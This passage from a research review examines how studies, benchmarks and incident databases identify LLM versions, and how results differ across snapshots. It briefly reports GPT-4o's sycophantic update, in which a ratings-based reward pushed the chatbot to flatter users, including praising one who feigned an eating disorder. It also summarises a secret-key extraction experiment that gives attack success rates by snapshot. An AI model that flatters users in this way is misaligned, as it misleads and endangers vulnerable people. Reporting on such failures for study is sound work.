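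None of the 62 affected papers discussed the missing model version. Authors were much more open about some other weaknesses. Fifteen papers relied on labels that a language model had produced and nobody had properly checked, and 9 of them acknowledged this. Researchers may therefore omit the version because they don't realise it matters, rather than to hide it.

The test was strict, however. A missing quantization level could count against a paper that used a downloadable model, even if the authors had named the model correctly. A medical reviewer who looked only for a version name might have passed some of these papers.

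*Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 papers from two software engineering conferences in 2024. Eight papers named no particular model, only terms such as "LLM" or "ChatGPT". In 10 of the 18 papers that the researchers tried to reproduce, the code didn't specify a model snapshot. Those 18 were some of the best-documented papers in the sample, since 35 of the 85 shared no code or data and another 15 shared too little to be usable.

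When Angermeir and colleagues tried to repeat a study of translation between programming languages, they knew only that it had used GPT-4, so they had to pick a snapshot themselves and chose gpt-4-0613. In another case, the paper said the study had used the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, but the code didn't request that version. A survey of papers would have counted the second study as identifying its model, while a survey of code would not.

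*Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (Siddiq, Islam-Gomes and colleagues, 2025) is a larger survey that covers more recent papers. It checked 640 papers from 2020 to 2025 for missing version details and found gaps in 39.0% of those from 2024 and 40.8% of those from 2025. These figures also count missing version numbers for datasets and software packages, so a paper could name the exact model snapshot and still have a gap.

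Conferences award badges to papers whose authors share their materials, and for some badges reviewers also check that the materials work. Siddiq and colleagues found version gaps in 17 of the 34 badged papers from 2025. So reviewers who inspect a study's code don't necessarily make sure that it specifies every version.

*LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering (2026)* reached a very different result. It surveyed studies in which researchers used a language model as a research tool, for example to help analyse data. It found the specific model version for 65 of 69 tasks, but the date of the experiment much less often. Researchers who use a model as a tool may describe it more carefully than those who test one. The figure may also be high because the survey counted names like "GPT-4" as versions.

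In a survey described in *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering (2026)*, 87 of 89 researchers considered it essential for authors to name the model, and 82% stressed the exact version.

### Why the percentages can't be averaged

The same sentence in a paper could raise the average in two surveys and lower it in two others, because the surveys count different things. Suppose a paper says, "We tested GPT-4 on the ChatGPT website on 3 June 2023." Angermeir and colleagues would count it as naming a model, and Shan and colleagues would count it as giving a date or version. Suh and colleagues would count the date but probably not the version, and Huo and colleagues would probably conclude that the version wasn't fully described.

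| Survey | Sample | What counted | Share that met the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huo and colleagues | 137 health advice studies, found in October 2023 | Full description of the version | 0.7% |
| Suh and colleagues | 246 radiology studies, 2022–2024 | Exact version | 27.6% |
| Shan and colleagues | 30 diagnosis studies, 2023–2025 | Version or access date | 60% |
| Evertz and colleagues | 72 security papers, 2023–2024 | Enough detail to identify every model, including quantization | At most 14% |
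| Angermeir and colleagues | 85 software engineering papers, 2024 | Any named model | 91% |
| Angermeir and colleagues | Code from 18 of those papers | A snapshot set in the code | 44% |
| Siddiq and colleagues | 640 software engineering papers, 2020–2025 | No version gaps for models, datasets or software | 68% |
| *LLM-Assisted Empirical Software Engineering* | 69 research tasks | Specific model version | 94% |

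The samples also differ in ways that affect the results. Shan and colleagues left out studies that didn't specify the type or size of model, so their count omits some of the worst reporting. Angermeir and colleagues took most of their papers from one conference, but added seven from another because those papers had badges. Three of the software and security samples include papers from the same 2024 conference, so an average across the surveys may count some papers more than once.

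The low figures from Huo, Suh and Evertz and their colleagues are the most relevant to attribution, because all three teams checked whether papers reported something close to an exact model version. The rates they found differ, but in each field most papers did not report this.

### Papers from 2025 and 2026

There doesn't seem to be a survey of version reporting in a representative sample of papers from 2025 and 2026. The closest is *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026), which examined 40 evaluations (25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one report from an AI laboratory) that appeared between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026. Seven of the 40 (17.5%) gave a dated snapshot or something equally precise. Others gave only a family or product name, such as "GPT-4o" or "Copilot".

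Iacono chose the papers by hand to cover a wide range of subjects and coded them alone, so 17.5% isn't an estimate for the whole field. The true figure could well be lower, because Iacono excluded papers that said too little about the model or the timing, and because every paper in the sample tested at least one OpenAI model. OpenAI has offered dated snapshots for years, so these researchers often had a precise name available.

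Iacono's own paper shows how hard this advice can be to follow. It discloses that GPT-5.6 Sol Pro helped with searching, calculations and drafting. But Iacono used the model through ChatGPT and couldn't identify a fixed snapshot or say how ChatGPT had routed the requests.

Recent papers also tend to cover old models. The newest model in each paper was typically 281 days old at publication, and 395 days old in journal articles. In three preprints from 15 July 2026, the newest models tested were 455 to 722 days old. Readers can therefore infer little from a 2026 publication date about which version of a model was tested, especially if the provider updated it several times under one name.

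In *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026) studied a much larger sample but looked only at abstracts. They used a language model to extract model names from biomedical abstracts from 2022 to 2026, then discarded names such as "ChatGPT" and "Claude" as too vague. The 50 most common models had 8,931 mentions in 5,242 papers, including 2,480 of GPT-4 and 1,318 of GPT-4o.

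Wolfrath and colleagues measured how soon providers retire the models that researchers write about. In 41.6% of the mentions, the provider had already retired the model when the paper came out or was due to retire it within two years. Of 172 papers that mentioned Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 57 appeared after Anthropic had withdrawn it. The study's totals don't show how many authors reported a snapshot, because Wolfrath and colleagues merged different names for the same model, and a paper without a version in its abstract might give one in the methods section.

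The 41.6% figure is already out of date. When Wolfrath and colleagues checked retirement dates in July 2026, they listed none for GPT-4o, but OpenAI has since scheduled the "gpt-4o" alias to shut down in January 2027. Papers about GPT-4o published after mid-January 2025 would now fall within the two years, which could raise the share to as much as 56%.

When a paper doesn't specify which version of a model it tested, the version is harder to identify after the model is retired. While all the GPT-4o snapshots are available, a reader can run the paper's questions on each one and see which comes closest to the published answers, though the match might not be conclusive. Readers can't make this comparison once the snapshots are shut down.

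### Undated names in recent papers

Some exact version names no longer look like version names, which is now a further problem for surveyors. *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline (2026)* gives an unusually full list of the models its authors used in April and May 2026. The list includes the dated name "gpt-5.4-mini-2026-03-17" for an OpenAI model, but only "claude-opus-4-7" for Claude Opus 4.7. The authors explain that Anthropic and Google didn't offer dated snapshots and warn that those models could change without notice.

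*MC-CXR (2026)*, a test of how well models interpret chest X-rays, gives a similar warning about the models it used in May 2026. It describes the names Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash as aliases and reports that none of the APIs returned a fixed snapshot identifier with its answers.

Both warnings seem to overstate the problem for Claude. Anthropic's policy is to keep the weights fixed for each model ID, so "claude-opus-4-7" identifies a snapshot as precisely as a dated name would. A surveyor who searched for dates would wrongly conclude that the authors hadn't identified the version, and the authors apparently thought they couldn't identify it.

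It is just as easy to mistake an alias such as "gpt-4o" for a fixed name, because it looks much like "claude-opus-4-7", which is fixed. Anyone surveying published evaluations therefore needs to check each provider's naming rules as they stood on the test date. Authors could make this check unnecessary by stating whether the name they used was fixed.

*Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement (2026)* proposes that every evaluation should state how firmly its authors can identify the model, just as it states the temperature setting. At one level, the provider promises that the weights behind a model name won't change, although the software around them may. At a higher level, the researchers run the model themselves, record a hash of its weights, and fix the software and type of hardware. Authors who know only the name of a model on a shared service should limit their conclusions to how that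 service behaved during the test period.

### Benchmarks and developers' reports

Benchmark papers introduce the tests that other researchers and companies use, so gaps in these papers can carry over into later evaluations. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) opens with two published scores, about ten points apart, for what was nominally the same model on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still weren't sure which score to cite, partly because the teams that reported the scores had connected the model to different software and one team's software had since changed.

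They then examined 12 well-known benchmark papers, eight of them about AI agents. Only two fully disclosed how the authors had run the models. To pass, a paper had to specify the model, the software that ran it, the sampling settings and the number of attempts behind each score. For a closed model, it also had to give the test date. The original SWE-bench paper, for instance, names "GPT-4" and "Claude 2" but doesn't give the test dates. One person did all the scoring, so another auditor might have decided some borderline cases differently.

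Developers know exactly which version they tested, but their reports don't always identify it. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, doesn't. Sometimes the version in a developer's announcement isn't the one the public receives.

When Meta released Llama 4 Maverick for download on 5 April 2025, it also announced a second-place score of 1417 on LMArena, a leaderboard on which people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", a version that Meta had tuned for conversation and hadn't released. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena later tested it.

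Meta's announcement called the tested model an experimental chat version, and the leaderboard entry had a specific name. A survey that checked only for a version name would probably have counted the model as fully identified. But LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised, and it updated its policies. Readers needed to know how the tested version was related to the released one. Under the STREAM standard, companies should report this for chemical and biological tests.

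OpenAI's o3 shows that a score from one version of a model may not apply to a later one. In December 2024, the ARC Prize Foundation tested a preview of o3 on ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles. The preview scored 75.7%, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and the foundation tested it on the same set. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort.

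OpenAI confirmed that the released model was different from the preview, and the foundation relabelled the earlier results "o3-preview". The amount of computation had also changed, so the scores don't show how much of the drop came from the model. Anyone who still cites 87.5% as the score of "o3" attributes an unreleased version's result to the public model. Adding a snapshot name would correct that mistake, but readers would also need the effort setting to understand the 12-point gap between the released model's two scores.

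## How often incident databases identify the model involved

Nobody appears to have published a count of how many incident records identify the model version, but there is evidence about which fields editors fill in and what some entries contain. The two best-known databases, the AI Incident Database (AIID) and the AIAAIC Repository, had no field for the version in 2024, and AIID still has none. Editors can still mention the version in an entry's summary, so the missing field doesn't show how often entries omit it.

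### How editors build an entry

The AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) repository covers disputes about AI as well as harms. Agarwal and Nene (2025), in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, submitted an incident to each database to test the process. Anyone can submit an incident, and editors review it before publication, but reporting is voluntary and brings no reward. As of May 2024, the eight websites that had supplied the most AIID reports were all news outlets, led by the Guardian with 143. Seven names, one of them "Anonymous", accounted for about 70% of AIID's incidents.

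An editor at the AI Incident Database (AIID) starts with a source, such as a news story, and saves its full text as a "report". The editor then attaches the report to an existing incident or creates a new one, so a single incident can have dozens of reports. Under AIID's October 2026 guide, the best basis for a new incident is a primary document that the public can read, such as a court filing or a regulator's notice, followed by a well-sourced news story. The editor then writes a title and a summary of about 500 characters and fills in the other fields.

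AIID keeps the full text of its sources, so a reader could find a snapshot name in a court filing even if the editor left it out of the summary. But most sources are news stories, and *From Incidents to Insights* cites four earlier studies that criticised such stories for containing too little technical detail.

### Fields for the model and its version

*Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) proposes fields for incident databases and reports which ones AIID and AIAAIC had as of September 2024, when AIID held 759 incidents and AIAAIC held 1,009. AIID has since added a place for the system's name, as the last column shows.

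| Field | AIAAIC, September 2024 | AIID, September 2024 | AIID guide, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application name | Yes | No | Yes, under "implicated systems" |
| Application version | No | No | No |
| Type of technology | Yes | No | Yes, under "implicated systems" |
| Developer and deployer | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| People affected | No | Yes | Yes |
| Cause | No | No | No |

Agarwal and Nene's comparison isn't reliable in every detail. For example, it lists AIAAIC as having no incident summary, while their other paper counts a description among the fields that both databases share. But they state in both the text and the table that neither database had version numbers, and their proposed list of fields includes "the specific version of the AI application in use".

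For an incident involving ChatGPT, an AIID editor might enter "ChatGPT", "Large language models" and "Chatbots" under implicated systems. The editor could also enter a specific snapshot, such as "gpt-4o-2024-08-06". However, editors merge tags that refer to the same thing, such as abbreviations and alternative spellings. The merging rules require a company and its product to stay separate but don't cover versions, so another editor could later merge the snapshot's tag into "GPT-4o".

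Older entries are less complete. Editors should name a specific system in every new incident if the evidence supports it, but they don't have to research the system when they correct an old entry for another reason, so an empty field in an old entry may mean that nobody tried to identify the system.

Outside classification schemes add technical details to some entries. *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) lists AIID fields for the AI techniques used, the system's level of autonomy and a description of the system. Paeth and colleagues reported that one scheme covered 214 of AIID's more than 750 incidents and another covered 188. The second scheme, which classifies the technical causes of failures, labels facts as known or only likely. A version field could use the same labels, so an editor who had inferred a version from dates could mark it as likely.

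### When nobody has named the model

The AI Incident Database has used several tags for models that its sources don't identify. Its *Unknown large language model* page includes a romance scam, a South African court filing that cited non-existent cases, and a report by the consulting firm Deloitte for the Australian government that contained fabricated references. Its *Unspecified large language models* page includes an Alaskan school policy with invented citations and an experiment in which researchers posted AI-written comments on Reddit without telling other users.

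Across the two pages, editors also used five different tags for the developers of these models: "Unknown large language model developer", "Unnamed large language model developer", "Unnamed large language model developers", "Unspecified large language model developers" and "Unnamed generative AI companies". A researcher who searched for only one of these would miss the incidents under the other four and underestimate how often the developer was not identified.

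These tags mean that an editor didn't have the model's name, though someone else may have known it. The Reddit researchers presumably knew which models they had used. Deloitte acknowledged some use of generative AI, and its staff could probably have found out which tool produced the references.

AIID's editors now treat most "unknown" tags as errors to clean up. Their guide tells them to use an informative class such as "Generative AI developers" or leave the specific name out, and not to guess the developer from its market share or the style of the output. These rules are sensible, since a wrong name would be worse than none. But the cleanup will make missing names harder to count, because editors also add the class "Large language models" when they know the product. A researcher will have to look for entries with a class but no product name.

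### How rarely developers add details

The developer could fill many of these gaps after an incident. Since the start of 2023, AIID's editors have tagged reports that contain an official response from a company responsible for the system. *From Incidents to Insights* examined all 962 incidents in the database on 10 March 2025 and found that 48 (5%) had a tagged response.

Even that figure is too high. Editors had tagged 163 reports as responses, but 97% didn't meet AIID's own definition, which requires a public, official statement from an organisation allegedly responsible. Many described what victims, parents or legislators had done. Others quoted companies replying to journalists, often by blaming the user or another firm. One of these concerned a sepsis-prediction algorithm that made far more errors in a hospital than its developer had advertised. The developer's spokesperson replied that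 customers could tailor the model to their own practice. If the hospital had done so, even the developer's version number might not have identified the model it was using.

Only five reports were official responses volunteered by companies. They covered incidents such as Microsoft's chatbot Tay posting racist messages, a security robot colliding with a toddler, and Google's Gemini generating images of racially diverse Nazis. The companies promised to improve but didn't explain what they had learned or what they would do differently.

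In almost 45% of the 962 incidents, the organisation that built the system also operated it, so it was well placed to identify the version. Yet these incidents made up only 33% of those with a tagged response, which suggests that companies not knowing what happened doesn't fully explain the low number.

The 2026 guide defines a response as any concrete action taken because of an incident, including a lawsuit, a fine or a regulator's inquiry. This is closer to what editors were already tagging, but the number of responses may now rise without any improvement in disclosure. Researchers who want to know how often developers explain themselves will have to separate developers' explanations from other responses by hand.

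### What a count would have to measure

The closest published figure is from the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker*, where the system's developer is unknown in almost half of reported incidents. An entry that doesn't identify the developer is very unlikely to identify the model version, so probably not much more than half of the entries could identify the version.

That limit is rough. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that software based on a language model classified the tracker's 1,600 AIID incidents, and that the researchers have spot-checked the results but not systematically validated them. The figure also can't be compared directly with the 9.4% of incidents in *From Incidents to Insights* for which both the developer and the deployer were unknown. That percentage excludes incidents where only the developer is unknown, such as when a law firm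 submits false citations and nobody knows whose model it used.

The AI Incident Database's page for GPT-4o links the model to at least 11 incidents, and the database's two pages for unidentified models list another eight. None of these 19 incidents has a snapshot name in its title, or in its summary where the page includes one. This is a small sample limited to incidents with certain tags, and the attached reports could contain more detail.

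A proper survey would take a random sample of incidents and record separately whether each entry identified the developer, the product, the model family and the version. It would also need to check the attached reports, because an investigator could find a version that appears only in a court filing, but someone filtering the database would miss it. If none of 200 randomly sampled entries gave a version, the share of all entries that do would probably be below about 1.5%.

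The survey would also need to leave out entries that have no relevant model version, because counting them as omissions would make the reporting look worse than it is. AIAAIC, for example, includes entries on smog from gas turbines at an xAI data centre and on a lawsuit over the use of copyrighted works for training. Agarwal and Nene question whether such events are AI incidents at all.

### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

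OpenAI disclosed a lot about the update that made GPT-4o overly agreeable, but it didn't name a version. AIID doesn't seem to have an entry for the update. Its editors record specific events that caused harm or nearly did, and they normally exclude general criticism of a product. Some of the best-known examples of the agreeable behavior came from people testing the chatbot. In one, which *The User Is Always… a Genius!* attributes to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and the chatbot praised them for going hungry.

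The closest entry is Incident 1106, which covers chatbots that allegedly reinforced several people's delusions. Its reports describe cases from March to June 2025, and its tags include GPT-4o, GPT-4, Microsoft's Copilot and therapy chatbots. The update was live for only a few days of that period. The summary places one man's death in April but doesn't give the day, so it doesn't show whether he could have been using the updated version.

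OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains the update in unusual detail, tracing the behaviour to several training changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have favoured agreeable answers. Automated tests had looked good, but OpenAI had no specific test for excessive agreement before release. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

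The company also gave enough dates to reconstruct most of what users had:

| Dates in 2025 | GPT-4o in ChatGPT |
|---|---|
| Before 24 April | The previous version, except for a small group who tried the update early |
| 24 to 25 April | Either version, while OpenAI introduced the update |
| 25 April to late on 27 April | The update |
| Late on 27 April to 28 April | The update with a changed system prompt |
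| 28 April to about 29 April | Either version, while OpenAI reversed the update |
| By 2 May | The previous version |

A conversation from 26 April therefore almost certainly involved the update, while one from 24 or 28 April could have involved either version. Someone investigating a harm on 28 April would also need to know which system prompt was in use, because OpenAI had changed the prompt the night before to reduce the problem.

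Neither of OpenAI's posts about the GPT-4o update gives it a name. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* refers to the restored model only as "an earlier version", although ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI says it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since May 2024. The company admitted that it hadn't proactively announced this one and that its release notes had too little information.

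An incident report could identify the version as "the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025", which is precise enough for accountability. But nobody outside OpenAI can test that version now, and the API's dated snapshots aren't a reliable substitute because, according to Willison (2025), ChatGPT used a custom model.

### A death before the update

Incident 1192 concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide on 11 April 2025. His parents sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his dependence on it and that its safeguards had failed. The entry has nine reports and its summary names "ChatGPT-4o", but the entry doesn't identify the version he used or include a statement from OpenAI identifying it.

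OpenAI began releasing the April update, which made the model more agreeable, 13 days after his death. Unless he was in the small group that tried it early, any failure in his case must have involved an earlier version, and reversing the update wouldn't have fixed it.

Working out which earlier version he used is harder. He had reportedly used ChatGPT extensively for months, and OpenAI was updating GPT-4o every few months, so his conversations may have involved more than one version. Dated transcripts could narrow this down if readers also knew the dates of the earlier updates, and OpenAI's logs might identify the version behind each answer.

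Grouping the cases makes such differences easy to miss. OECD's *OpenAI Faces Lawsuits After GPT-4o AI Companion Linked to Mental Health Harms* (2026), an entry in another incident database, covers eight lawsuits over GPT-4o's "overly affirming responses". Its AI-generated summary treats GPT-4o as a single chatbot, so a reader could easily attribute all eight cases to the April update.

Another AIID entry, Incident 1783, concerns a 15-year-old boy in Lebanon whose parents blame ChatGPT for his suicide. The entry is tagged GPT-4o but dated 22 April 2026, more than two months after OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The conversations may have taken place earlier, the date may be that of a later event such as the lawsuit, or the tag may be wrong. Which explanation is correct matters for OpenAI, because a wrong tag would mean that a newer model was involved.

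### A chatbot that investigators may be able to identify

Incident 1104 covers the May 2025 bombing of a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, which killed one person and injured four. Two men reportedly used a chatbot to research explosives. The entry describes the chatbot only as "an unnamed AI chatbot" and tags it as an unknown large language model.

The entry doesn't name a developer, so the public doesn't know which company to ask about its safeguards. But the summary refers to records of the chatbot's answers, so somebody has seen part of the conversation. Those records might show the product and the time of each answer, which the company could use to look up the version. Investigators may therefore know the model, and AIID's editors can add it to the entry if it becomes public.

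### Questions the databases can't answer

AIID and AIAAIC can't show whether a fix worked. To judge whether reversing the April update worked, a researcher would need to sort harmful conversations by model version and compare how often they occurred. AIID's entries for GPT-4o usually give only one date, even if the conversations continued for months. Lawsuits and news stories can also appear long after the harm, so the number of new reports could rise after a successful fix.

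Incident dates can be misleading about which model version was involved. Incident 968, about a Russian disinformation network whose claims chatbots repeated, is tagged GPT-4o and dated 24 February 2022, more than two years before OpenAI released that model. The date marks the start of a long campaign, which is reasonable for a historical record, but a program that used it to infer the model version would get an impossible answer. Paeth and colleagues point out that a system may go through several versions during a long incident.

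The databases also cannot show whether one version fails more often than another. That comparison requires usage figures as well, as the earlier example of a chatbot with two versions showed. AIID's guide warns researchers not to treat incident counts as safety rates without those figures.

Missing versions also make it hard to recognise a repeated failure. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) introduced the "variant", an incident with the same system, similar harms and the same causes as a known one. The paper proposed collecting variants into large sets of harmful examples that developers could use for safety testing. But two incidents tagged GPT-4o may involve different weights, and if the system is unknown in either case, editors should record the incidents only as related. A developer who tested a new model on such a collection could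 still learn something useful, but couldn't tell which failures came from the same version.

*From Incidents to Insights* treats AIID mainly as a record of how companies, victims and governments respond to harm, and a product name is often enough for that. But checking whether a safety test predicted real harm requires knowing the model version. If a researcher had found that gpt-4o-2024-11-20 rarely encouraged delusions, Incident 1106 would neither support nor contradict the result, because the people in it may have been using a different version of GPT-4o.

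## How much results differ between versions and within one version

A version identifier is most useful when results differ more between versions than between repeated runs of the same version. Suppose the original Finch scores 70% on a test and the June update scores 80%. If repeated runs of each version stay within a point of those scores, a reader who knows the version can predict the score closely. If repeated runs vary by 15 points, knowing the version is little help in predicting the score, and the reader would learn more from a few extra runs.

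Researchers have found both situations. Which one they find depends partly on how much the model changed between versions, and partly on whether the reader is interested in an average over many questions or in a single answer.

### Snapshots under one name

An early comparison by Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) showed that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 changed substantially between their March and June 2023 versions, as Vasilyev (2026) notes in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*.

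Evertz and colleagues, who found that most security papers don't identify their models, also measured how much difference the version can make. They rebuilt an earlier method for detecting hateful posts on X. The original paper said only that it used "GPT-4", so they tried three snapshots:

| Snapshot | Hateful posts it found (recall) | Flagged posts that were hateful (precision) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
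| gpt-4-0613 | 82.05% | 87.07% | 88.70% |
| gpt-4-0125-preview | 41.03% | 95.52% | 77.16% |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 61.54% | 88.07% | 82.45% |

These percentages are consistent with a test of 416 posts, 156 of them hateful. If so, gpt-4-0613 found 128 of the hateful posts and gpt-4-0125-preview found 64. Evertz and colleagues don't report repeated runs of each snapshot, but random variation would have to change dozens of answers in the same direction to produce that gap.

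A more likely explanation is that the later snapshots apply a narrower definition of hate. For example, the oldest snapshot classified a post crudely insulting an unvaccinated person as identity hate, while gpt-4.1 labeled it toxic but not hateful because it didn't incite violence or hatred. Evertz and colleagues think a better prompt could probably correct this, but someone who reused the published prompt with the wrong snapshot would miss more than half of the hateful posts.

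The comparison exaggerates the problem slightly. The lowest recall came from a snapshot of GPT-4 Turbo, which Evertz and colleagues list separately from GPT-4 elsewhere in the paper, so careful authors might have given that snapshot a different name.

In a second experiment, they gave each model a secret key, told it to keep the key confidential, and made about 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack.

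| Model name | Snapshots, oldest first | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1106, 0125 | 4.63%, 16.11% |
| GPT-4 | 0314, 0613 | 9.56%, 8.05% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 1106, 0125, 2024-04-09 | 1.81%, 2.13%, 2.31% |
| GPT-4o | 2024-05-13, 2024-08-06, 2024-11-20 | 1.01%, 0.10%, 0.20% |

The newer GPT-3.5 Turbo snapshot revealed the key more than three times as often as the older one. If the attempts were independent, a gap this large would almost never occur by chance. A security result for "GPT-3.5 Turbo" is therefore of little use unless the snapshot is specified.

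Not every name in the table shows a clear difference between snapshots. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the two GPT-4 snapshots about a quarter of the time, and the three GPT-4 Turbo results are even closer. The May snapshot of GPT-4o failed about ten times and the August one about once, which is probably a real difference, but both rates are very low. Readers can't tell in advance which names cover snapshots with large differences, which is a good reason to record the snapshot every time.

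For downloadable models, the source of the copy mattered as well as the precision of its weights. Evertz and colleagues attacked CodeLlama 7B, a model for writing code, in versions from Ollama and from TheBloke, who publishes quantized models. At full precision, the attacks succeeded 18% of the time on one version and 19% on the other. At 8 bits, they succeeded 14% of the time on Ollama's version and 63% on TheBloke's. Differences in the surrounding software might explain some of this gap, since Evertz and colleagues treat the two sources as different inference engines. If a paper named only "CodeLlama 7B, 8-bit", readers could not tell which of the two 8-bit results applied.

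### Larger upgrades in 2026

Most of those OpenAI snapshots date from 2023 and 2024. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested newer models and measured both kinds of variation. Twelve models marked 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school exam, giving each a score from 0 to 1,000. Every model marked every essay three times, so Sunkavalli could separate the effect of changing the model from the effect of asking the same model again.

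When a model scored the same essay repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of about 43 points, averaged over the twelve models. The difference between two such scores would therefore have a standard deviation of about 61 points. The last column below shows each upgrade's average effect divided by the second figure.

| Upgrade | Average change in score | Change relative to the difference between two runs |
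|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 to 4.5 | +45 | 0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 | −133 | 2.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 | −19 | 0.3 |
| Amazon Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite | +125 | 2.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B to Llama 4 Maverick | −71 | 1.2 |

A student whose essay scored 19 points lower with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5 could easily have seen the same drop by submitting it to Opus 4.5 twice. But random variation mostly cancels out over 977 essays. The averages from two full runs of the same version would typically differ by only about 2 points, so even the 19-point change between versions is clear in the averages.

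The 133-point change is large enough to matter in both cases. If a school switched from Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 between two exams, its average score would fall by 133 points even if the students wrote as well as before. A head teacher who knew only that "Claude Sonnet" had marked both exams would probably blame the students or the teaching.

Sunkavalli also tested whether marking a fixed set of essays again after an update would catch such changes. With 20 essays, this detected each of the four larger changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the Opus change took about 100 essays.

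All twelve models ran on Amazon's cloud platform, and each upgrade may have changed the serving software as well as the weights. Sunkavalli therefore can't say how much of any change came from the weights alone.

Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, found even more clearly that results differ more between versions than between runs of one version. They asked models to grade how relevant a passage was to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3, and measured how often the model gave the same grade as a human. They ran each of five Gemini Flash versions three times. Each version's overall agreement rate varied by less than 0.1 percentage points between runs, while the rates for different versions ranged from 42.7% to 48.3%.

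Newer versions didn't always score higher. With the same prompt, agreement rose to 48.3% with Gemini 3.6 Flash, fell to 45.0% with 3.7, and recovered to 46.7% with 3.8. Moving from GPT-4o mini to GPT-5 mini cut agreement from 55.8% to 35.6%, but with a different method, in which the model answered a set of questions about each passage, the same move raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. So a reader with a score from an older model can't assume that the current one would do better, or infer the direction of the change from another test.

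An average can also improve while some answers get worse. When Yu and colleagues moved from Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite to 3.5 Flash Lite, overall agreement rose, but the newer model got wrong 5.7% of the judgements the older one had got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports the same pattern on six benchmarks. It also tested measures such as the model's confidence as predictors of which answers would get worse, and none worked across all tasks.

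This matters especially for incidents, which often involve only one answer. If Alder replaced MV-2041 with a version that scored higher on medical questions, the new version might still give the hospital the same dangerous answer, or a different dangerous one. To find out, someone would have to know which version gave the original answer and test the question on both versions.

These 2026 results are strong evidence for recording a model's full name, but weaker evidence for recording anything more specific. Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6 have different public names, so the full name is enough to tell them apart. Recent evidence is much scarcer on how much two snapshots differ when a provider sells both under the same name.

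### Replications with a guessed version

Angermeir and colleagues replicated five software engineering studies, but had to guess the model version. They ran most of the experiments 30 times. The table gives one result from each study.

| Task and measure | Original result | 95% range in the repeated runs | Outcome for the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translating Python programs, success rate | 79.9% | 45.6–55.3% | Not reproduced |
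| Summarising PHP code, score | 19.99 | 16.6–17.0 | Not reproduced |
| Writing text-search patterns, score | 11.8 | 7.5–9.2 | Not reproduced |
| Finding security flaws, precision | 75.2% | 53.1–81.5% | Partly reproduced |
| Parsing computer logs, score | 0.953 | 0.952–0.953 | Partly reproduced |

The most striking case is the translation study, for which Angermeir and colleagues had guessed that the model was gpt-4-0613. Their best result in 15 runs was 56%, far below the published 79.9%. For translations from Go, the published result was 85.5%, while theirs ranged from 50.1% to 54.5%. Random variation within gpt-4-0613 therefore can't explain the gap.

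A different snapshot might explain the lower score, but so might the software that ran the translated programs. The original study didn't supply a ready-made environment for its five programming languages, so Angermeir and colleagues built one from the version numbers in the paper. If a component behaved differently, a correct translation could have failed the test. They didn't isolate the cause, so we don't know how much knowing the exact model version would have narrowed the gap.

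Angermeir and colleagues repeated the study of security flaws 30 times with gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, and precision in one setup ranged from 50% to 82%. The published figure of 75.2% falls within that range, so they counted it as likely to be reproducible. But the original study included only two runs, and could have reported a much lower figure using the same snapshot. Accuracy in that setup varied much less, from 50% to 54%.

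Angermeir and colleagues found no link between fixing the model version and reproducing the original result. Their table lists one of the two partly reproduced studies, and one of the three that failed, as having fixed the version, although their text says the failed study never stated one. With only five studies, a link would have to be extremely strong to show up, so this result is no reason to stop recording versions. Missing scripts, incompatible software and bugs caused most of the problems, which suggests that a version name alone is rarely enough to repeat a study.

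### Repeating exactly the same request

Even with everything recorded, the same snapshot may give different answers to the same request. *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement* describes how Zhu and Zhang found this while preparing a different study. They needed a model to rank ten candidate solutions to arithmetic problems, and had decided in advance to go ahead only if at least 99% of the rankings stayed the same when they repeated the requests a day later. They repeated 100 requests character for character, with the temperature at 0, and only 78 of the rankings stayed the same.

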